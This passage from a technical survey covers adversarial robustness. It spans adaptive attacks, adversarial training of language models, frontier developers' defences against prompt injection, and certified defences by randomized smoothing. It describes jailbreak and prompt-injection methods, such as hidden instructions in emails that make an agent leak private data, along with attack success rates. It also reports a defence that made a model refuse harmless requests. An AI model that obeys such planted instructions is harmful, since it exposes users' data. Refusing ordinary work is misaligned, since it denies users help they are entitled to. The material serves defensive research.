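Designing an adaptive attack still took an expert, and in 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could design one. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, but most of the code no longer worked, often because it depended on outdated software. They were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 tidier versions of known defences from a Google self-study course.

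The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limits. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Success can be checked automatically, and the task is the same work that researchers in the field publish.

The agent worked in four stages, and most failures came early. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, it got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and full PGD broke 11, or 21%. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the tidier course exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

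Newer models soon scored higher. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. Several agents combined broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. These models are well over a year old, and AI agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so current agents would probably break considerably more of the real defences.

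The low early scores are poor evidence that the surviving defences are sound, since an agent that cannot run a program has not tested its security. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a successful attack as a definitive break, because some of their implementations were simplified or did not use the best settings.

### Slowing progress and the predicted ceiling

Researchers can use AutoAttack to track robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. The 2017 network scores 44.04%, and the best network in Croce and Hein's tests, from 2019, scores 59.53%, a gain of 15.5 percentage points in two years. The next 11.5 points took about four years, bringing the record to 71.07% by 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024.

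They wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. To find out, they adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven image generators (some of them the same model run for fewer steps) that differed in how closely their output resembled real CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiments used over 10²² arithmetic operations in total. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula of a kind already common in research on language models:

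loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fitted formula made accurate predictions for two sets of images not used in the fitting.

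The formula showed that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.59%, while an earlier network with 267 million weights reached 70.69%. The 73.71% network used 300 million different synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as in the original training set, and more than 10²¹ operations.

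Even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. They suggest that if such a simple dataset is this hard, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical.

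The extrapolation is very uncertain because it spans so many orders of magnitude, and it applies to one family of networks trained in one way. A better training method could change both the compute required and the maximum robustness achievable. The conclusion that scaling up current methods would take a prohibitive amount of compute is more certain than the exact figure, since it would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

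To compare people with their best network, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling. The attack had visibly changed many of the images they got wrong. Some no longer showed a clear object, and others seemed to show an object from the wrong class. A network that classified these images as people do would also be marked wrong on them.

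The match with the ceiling may be partly luck. Three researchers are a very small sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures when unaltered, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and the researchers might have done worse against changes designed to fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the participants (the three people and GPT-4) could recognise the labelled object. Removing those images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, which leaves the gap unchanged at about 17 points.

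## Adversarial training for language models

When researchers apply Mądry and colleagues' min-max method to text, the weight update works much as it does for images, but the attack doesn't carry over because searching for the worst prompt takes too much compute.

### Searching over tokens

Projected gradient descent changes an input in small steps, which works for pixel values but not for tokens, because there are no intermediate values between two tokens. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is easy to compute. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no token. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick substitutions that might help, and has to run the model on each one to find out whether it does.

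The best-known automated search for adversarial prompts is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested defences against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations across two models to optimise a 20-token string. Strong adversarial training on images uses fewer than ten gradient steps per attack, so the text attack needs roughly 50,000 times as many evaluations as a ten-step image attack. Jain and colleagues put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, which is closer to the ratio for a one-step attack.

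In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, using an A100, a data-centre chip. At that speed, the attacks for a batch of 64 prompts would take 21 hours of chip time, and training needs hundreds of batches.

Text also has no natural equivalent of the perturbation ball, which limits how far an attacker can change an image. That limit makes sense for image classifiers because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an attack. A language model, however, should refuse to help make a nerve agent however the request is worded, so, as Rando and colleagues point out, closeness to an original prompt is not a meaningful limit. Jain and colleagues add that attackers gain little by making changes hard to notice, because nobody inspects prompts by eye. They suggest limiting how much computation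 the attacker can use instead.

The loss is also hard to specify, because no formula defines a harmful reply. Automated attacks usually maximize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help.

Jain and colleagues tried to avoid the search by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on a mix of 80% ordinary instructions and 20% harmful prompts that people had written, each paired with a refusal. GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time without this training and 95% to 96% with it. When they also trained the model away from the harmful replies in the dataset, it began repeating single words and became unusable.

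### A stored pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues made the search affordable by spreading it over the whole training run. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, borrows from the "free" adversarial training of image classifiers, which also lets attacks build up over several updates. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
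2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model, and return it to the pool.
3. Update the model's weights to lower three losses added together.
4. After every 50 updates, replace 20% of the pool with fresh prompts, to keep the attacks varied.

The "away" loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply the attack aims for. The "toward" loss is −log q, where q is the probability of a fixed refusal. The third loss is the usual one for fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and without it the model might learn to refuse everything. With 500 updates in total, an attack typically gets a few dozen steps of GCG before it is replaced, while a full attack runs for 500 steps.

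Training Mistral 7B with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while the standard instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored 6.5. Robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG, especially those in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent English.

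The loss of usefulness was larger than the MT-Bench score implied. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests phrased as commands, such as a request to tell a story. Most of the harmful prompts in its training data were commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse that grammatical form. It answered some harmful requests that were phrased politely. Standard knowledge tests missed the excessive refusals because they omit the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and the model refused much less without it.

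### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings directly. An embedding is a list of continuous values, so projected gradient descent works on it as it does on pixels. The altered embeddings match no text that anyone could type, but the researchers hoped that a model trained to withstand them would also withstand attacks in real text. Their basic objective is

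min over θ of the average, over (x, y, z), of [ −log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(z | E(x) + δ) ]

- x is a harmful prompt, and E(x) is its sequence of embeddings.
- y is a refusal, and z is a harmful reply.
- p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives a reply.
- δ is the change, within a small ball around each token's embedding, that the attack finds to make z as likely as possible.

Perturbations are again confined to a ball, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The second term could fall without limit as z becomes less likely, so the researchers weaken each term once it passes a set value. One version of the method, CAT, adds a loss on ordinary conversations. Another, CAPO, instead penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

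An attack in Xhonneux and colleagues' method takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2 uses 2,565 forward and five backward passes to update one prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a full training run with R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as one with their method. But they assume 2,000 R2D2 updates, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Correcting for that alone lowers the ratio to about 75.

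"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports results for five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On Zephyr 7B, an attack called PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% of the time after R2D2. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the other models trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini, trained with CAPO, resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests and could easily have missed a true success rate of several per cent. Gemma, the smallest model, became no more robust when it was given the same fine-tuning without attacks, which is good evidence that the gains came from training against attacks.

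CAT lowered scores on standard tests of ability slightly more than R2D2 did, but it caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests. A larger ball of allowed perturbations or a weaker penalty for changing the original model made the result more robust but less capable, and extreme settings made it robust but useless. The researchers lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion weights or more.

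Later work shows that the protected region is small. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), attackers who could change embeddings freely succeeded almost every time against every defence tested, with changes that hardly altered the embeddings' length or direction. The researchers could compare defences only by restricting the attacker, for example to changing 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each embedding of Gemma 2 9B. This weakness matters less for a model that customers reach over the internet, because they can send text but not embeddings. Someone who has the weights can attack the embeddings, but can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

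Researchers are still developing the approach. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor called MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks and takes a similar time to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why training on altered embeddings protects against text attacks.

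### Perturbing internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the attack deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the numbers each layer of a transformer passes on. Later layers represent more abstract features of the text, so the researchers expected training against changes there to suppress a harmful behaviour itself, rather than one way of asking for it. They used projected gradient descent to find changes of limited size to the activations at four layers that made a harmful reply more likely, then trained the model to refuse despite those changes.

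Their jailbreak experiments used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer chip hours. Chip hours are the better measure of compute because a chip can run many of GCG's passes at once.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on harmful prompts to make refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely. The last column adds both embedding and activation attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the activation attacks.

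| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GCG success rate | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success rate | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success rate when the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
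| Relative training computation | None | 1 | 9 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and takes a ninth of the computation. The adversarial part matters more against PAIR, where refusal training alone seems to have made the model slightly worse. Adversarial training also lowers the score on the knowledge test by about 2.5 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues managed to break the finished model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

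### Adversarial fine-tuning at the developers

Frontier developers have described a looser procedure, in which people or automated systems find attacks, the developer adds them to the fine-tuning data, and the cycle repeats with the next model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. In its main scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in an email to make Gemini send them the user's private data.

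The team built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and calendars and has access to invented private data.
2. They ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, then used those to generate thousands more and planted them in the conversations.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a good reply by adding a warning to the prompt. A separate classifier then checked that the reply did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker.

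They fine-tuned the model on these pairs of conversation and reply, and also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared replies. They then tested the new model with fresh attacks. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The table shows how often each attack extracted a passport number.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
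|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks (fluent text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (fluent text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Most of the fall came from attacks that use random-looking tokens, and R2D2 had likewise helped most against GCG. The strongest fluent-text attack still succeeded almost every time through the calendar tool. The two Gemini versions differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the adversarial training contributed. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in fluent text, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better.

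They also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and they note that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without new attacks.

The training did not noticeably affect general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' votes. However, a simple warning in the prompt worked better than the training against the strongest attack. It cut the attack's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which would get in the way when a user wants to share some.

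OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous loop of attacking and retraining the company's browser agent. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, tests each planted instruction on a simulated copy of the agent. It receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see, and revises its attempt several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. The company gave no success rates for Atlas and said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its 2026 figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it trained against a similar attacker, show a large improvement but still some successful attacks.

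Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and ignoring instructions planted in simulated web pages. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Adding classifiers and other safeguards to Opus 4.5 reduced the rate to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be around 2%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

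With jailbreaks, too, old attacks fail while adaptive ones sometimes work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive method, a tree-of-attacks search, got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests, or about 900.

### What remains of the min-max method

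These developers still attack the model and train it on the attacks that worked, but they drop much of the original mathematics. Gemini's fine-tuning amounts to

min over θ of the average, over (x, a) in A, of L(θ, x with a inserted, r)

where A is a stored collection of attacks, a is one planted instruction, x is the conversation around it and r is the good reply. The inner maximum has gone. Mądry and colleagues attack the current weights before every update, so the attacks keep up with the network as it changes. Gemini's attacks came from a separate search before fine-tuning, so the model could learn to resist those attacks while others still worked. OpenAI's attacker, which searches again after the agent has been retrained, comes closer to the original method.

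There is no longer a set of allowed changes either, so a good result covers only the collected attacks and any that resemble them. Shi and colleagues say that nobody can list every possible attack, so they don't claim that the model is truly robust.

Developers gained something by giving up the ball, because they can train on realistic emails and web pages.

### Stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether published defences for language models survive an attacker who adapts to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient-based methods and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time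 against most of the defences.

Among the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, three fine-tune a model on attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of prompt injections and 96% of the time with adaptive search. StruQ, also designed against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Circuit Breakers, which like latent adversarial training works on a model's internal activations, failed against every jailbreak target. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the early history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only training on attacks optimised during the training itself gave real robustness.

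A min-max objective isn't sufficient either. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, had been fine-tuned with one, and the new attacks got past it every time. Separate filters did little better. Three of the four in the study let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Jain and colleagues had found in 2023 that simple filters worked surprisingly well, but the attacks available at the time were probably too weak to reveal the problem.

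These results don't measure how secure a commercial product is. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget, and in the filter tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score. They also tested each defence largely in isolation, while developers combine several, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers.

On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. This is a problem for adversarial training, which is only as good as the attacks it trains on. The best attacker for image classifiers is a short program that can run before every weight update. In 2025, the best attackers for language models were large groups of people, who can contribute examples between training rounds but can't take part in every step. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's,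 are an attempt to automate attacks as strong as those people find.

### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers may make it more robust without any adversarial training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. As the models used more computation on reasoning, the success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero, although the researchers had done no adversarial training for those tasks. Important exceptions included some new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

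In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning stayed hidden. If the attacker could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that longer reasoning has more places where harmful material can appear, even if the model finally refuses.

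Longer reasoning also seems to work best when combined with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, such as those trained on attacked data. The paper suggests this is because a model can apply its safety instructions to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data.

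Claude Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to repeated prompt injections when operating a graphical interface, even with extended reasoning switched on. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the chance over 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attack, even without safeguards.

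## Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. This makes it possible to prove that every attack below a certain size will fail, whereas adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack would fail.

### The certified radius

Take an ordinary classifier f and an image x, and add independent random noise to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to such copies:

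g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

- ε is the noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero. N(0, σ²I) is the notation for this.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
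- p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A.
- p_B is the probability of the runner-up label, B.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.
- R is the certified radius, measured as ℓ2 (straight-line) distance.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. An attacker must change the image by at least that much to get a different answer. A change of length 1.0 could move a single pixel value across its whole range, or a thousand values by 8 brightness levels each.

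With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the cloud shifts by δ but keeps its shape. When δ is small compared with σ, the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily. The classifier f then receives nearly the same mix of images in both cases, so the vote can't change much, however erratic f is.

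The exact limit comes from imagining the worst possible f. It must give label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, but as little as possible of the shifted one. An argument from statistics, similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that this classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the distance to that boundary then matters. The original centre is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from it, and the attack brings the centre closer by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The share of A in the shifted cloud is therefore at least

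Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. With two labels, A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 1 moves the cloud by two standard deviations, and the "cat" share falls from 99% to 63% at worst. At length 1.16 it could reach 50%.

The proof uses only f's vote shares, so it works for a network of any size and design. This was the method's main advantage over other certified defences.

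### The limit set by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to count how often it appears. From that count they compute a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula. Otherwise they don't certify the image.

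The number of noisy copies sampled limits the certified radius. If all n copies get the same label, the best available lower bound on p_A, the probability of that label under noise, is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 0.5, the method can't certify a radius above about 1.9, even for a classifier that gives every possible image the same label. Sampling a million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. Increasing σ also raises the limit, but the added noise hides more of the image.

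### Results on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. They certified 500 ImageNet test images at several noise levels.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Share of images classified correctly and certified to that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
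| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying an image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies: with 100 of them, it took 0.15 seconds.

These radii are small by the ℓ∞ measure, which limits the change to each pixel value. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, explain that dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of pixel values gives an ℓ∞ radius. Each ImageNet picture had 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 protects against changes of only about a third of one brightness level per value. Kumari and colleagues also found that most later refinements of the method added computation.

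### From pixels to tokens

Normally distributed noise doesn't work on text because tokens are discrete. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed an alternative for images that hides most of the pixels at random instead of adding noise. It was designed for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. The median certificate covered 8 changed pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet.

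Random ablation of text follows the same steps. The system randomly keeps k of a prompt's n tokens, hides the rest, and classifies what is left. It repeats this many times and takes a vote.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. Any copy that hides all d of them is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so it gets the same answer. The share of such copies is C(n−d, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. Every other copy might change its answer, so the vote can shift by at most

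Δ = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

With two possible answers, the result cannot change if p_A − Δ is above one half. The table shows what this requires for a 100-token prompt when the system keeps 20 tokens.

| Tokens changed | Largest possible shift in the vote | Vote share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Above 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | Above 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.49 | Above 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Impossible |

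Keeping only 5 tokens would raise the limit to 12 changes, but the classifier would have to judge a 100-token prompt from five scattered tokens. Keeping half the tokens or more makes it impossible to certify even one change, because the changed token appears in at least half of the copies.

A jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt. Turning a request for a weapon recipe into a scene from a novel, for example, changes every token and probably adds hundreds more. Every copy then changes too, so Δ is 1 and no vote share is high enough to give a certificate.

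Very small changes can also alter what a prompt means. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* that changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". A good safety classifier should give different answers for the two, so a certificate covering even one changed token would be wrong.

### Turning free text into a yes-or-no question

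Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over a model's answers, but a language model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so counting each distinct reply as a separate label would almost never produce a majority. The vote in certified defences for language models is therefore on a simpler question.

The simplest question to certify is whether the prompt is harmful, which a detector can determine without the main model generating any text. The certificate then covers only the detector's classification. It gives no protection if the detector misses a harmful request in its plain form, and it does not limit what the main model generates once a prompt has passed.

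Another option is to let the model reply to every noisy copy and have a judge, usually a second language model, label each reply safe or unsafe. This certifies something closer to what users care about, but it depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues considered this option but expected that it might give no useful bound, and they settled on detectors instead. They had also considered certifying that a reply doesn't begin with "sure", the word many automated attacks aim for, but this wouldn't protect against attacks with a different aim.

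SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the replies are jailbroken. Its guarantee depends on the attacker's added text being "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k of its characters have changed. That is plausible for the random-looking strings that GCG produces. But a request in fluent English usually still works after a few typing errors, so the guarantee doesn't apply to fluent attacks, which adversarial fine-tuning also handled worst.

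### Certificates against added text

Attacks like GCG leave the harmful request as it is and add a string of tokens at the end, which makes them much easier to certify against than a rewritten prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) does this without any noise, using a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again.
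3. Continue until a chosen number of tokens, say 20, have gone.
4. Treat the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is exactly the original request. The procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone, so its certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts with no added tokens.

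The drawback is that a harmless prompt is blocked if it fails any check. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a request about bombs when "shelter" is erased. Accuracy on safe prompts falls as the number of erased tokens grows, especially when Llama 2 is the filter.

The method's main limitation is running time, which increases when the attacker can put text anywhere in the prompt. Defending against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. In a 100-token prompt, defending against a single block of added text at any position would take about 1,800 checks, and defending against three added tokens scattered through the prompt would take about 167,000.

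*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) combines random token selection with Gaussian noise on the token embeddings. Other certificates treat every changed token as equally serious, but this one also accounts for how far each change moves the embedding, so it can distinguish a near-synonym from an unrelated word. The method pads the prompt with a fixed number of dummy tokens and treats an added suffix as a replacement for them, so the certificate covers any suffix that fits within the padding.

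### Certificates against changed tokens

Chen and colleagues extended the worst-case argument to any kind of random noise by treating it as a knapsack problem, a standard exercise in choosing items under a weight limit. The items are all the noisy texts that the system could produce, and a hypothetical detector chooses which ones to flag as harmful. Each text's weight is its probability under the original prompt, and the weights of the flagged texts must add up to p_A, the share that the real detector flags. The worst detector is the one whose flagged texts have the lowest total probability under the attacked prompt.

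The worst-case detector first flags the texts that are least probable under the attacked prompt relative to the original, and continues until the flagged texts' total probability under the original reaches p_A. The share of attacked copies it still flags is a floor for every real detector with the same p_A. With normally distributed noise, this gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' formula. If the detector can answer only yes or no, a slower calculation gives a somewhat higher floor.

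The guaranteed minimum is very low for text. Suppose the system hides each token with probability 0.1 and the attacker changes four tokens. Noisy copies of the original and altered prompts can match only when all four tokens are hidden, which happens in one copy in 10,000. So even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original prompt, the guarantee is only that it will flag at least about 0.01% of the copies after the attack, far short of a majority.

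Chen and colleagues avoided this by dropping the majority rule. Their system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies. They chose that threshold because, if a detector raises no false alarms on 100,000 noisy copies of harmless requests, its false-alarm rate is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens. That is close to the maximum of 2.12 that Chen and colleagues estimated from the number of key words in each request, but the requests were very short. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated maximum rose to 14.6 tokens, while the best certificate, with Llama 3 8B as the detector, covered 6.84. For added suffixes, the average certificate covered 6.41 tokens, while attackers commonly add about 20. The abstract gives the 6.41 figure for GPT-4o, but the results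 table gives it for Llama 3 8B.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms instead of hiding them, and discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. It certifies ChatGPT-3.5 on tasks with short, fixed answers, which need no safety judge. The certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words for judging the tone of film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news stories by topic, and 1.16 for solving school mathematics problems.

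These figures depend on two choices that weaken the guarantee. Wang and colleagues multiply the largest possible shift, Δ, by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the synonyms preserve meaning. Any value below 1 increases the certified radius, but the factor is an assumption about the model. They also have a language model cut each text down to its most important words, and they count changes to the shortened text. A real attacker changes the original text, where one new word might affect which other words the model keeps.

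### An error in a 2026 certificate

The largest reported radii for a language model come from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, is a form of random ablation. It always keeps the developer's instructions and the chat formatting, and hides a random part of the user's text by stopping the model from attending to it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge from partial text whether a request is safe. The vote is on whether to refuse or comply.

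In the paper's preferred setting, the system keeps 70% of the user's tokens. The paper reports a median certificate of 8 changed tokens in this setting, and an average of 14.6 in tests with GCG.

Those certificates do not follow from the proof. If ρ is the share of copies that an attack leaves unchanged, the proof shows that p_A − p_B must exceed 2(1 − ρ). The printed theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3. The correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

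The method therefore certifies nothing at this setting. It could certify one change if it kept 40% of the tokens, and at most 6 if it kept 10%, compared with the 28 that Cheng and colleagues report. Keeping fewer tokens also lowers the model's MMLU score, from 67.9% with 70% of the tokens to 62.4% with 40% and 34.2% with 10%.

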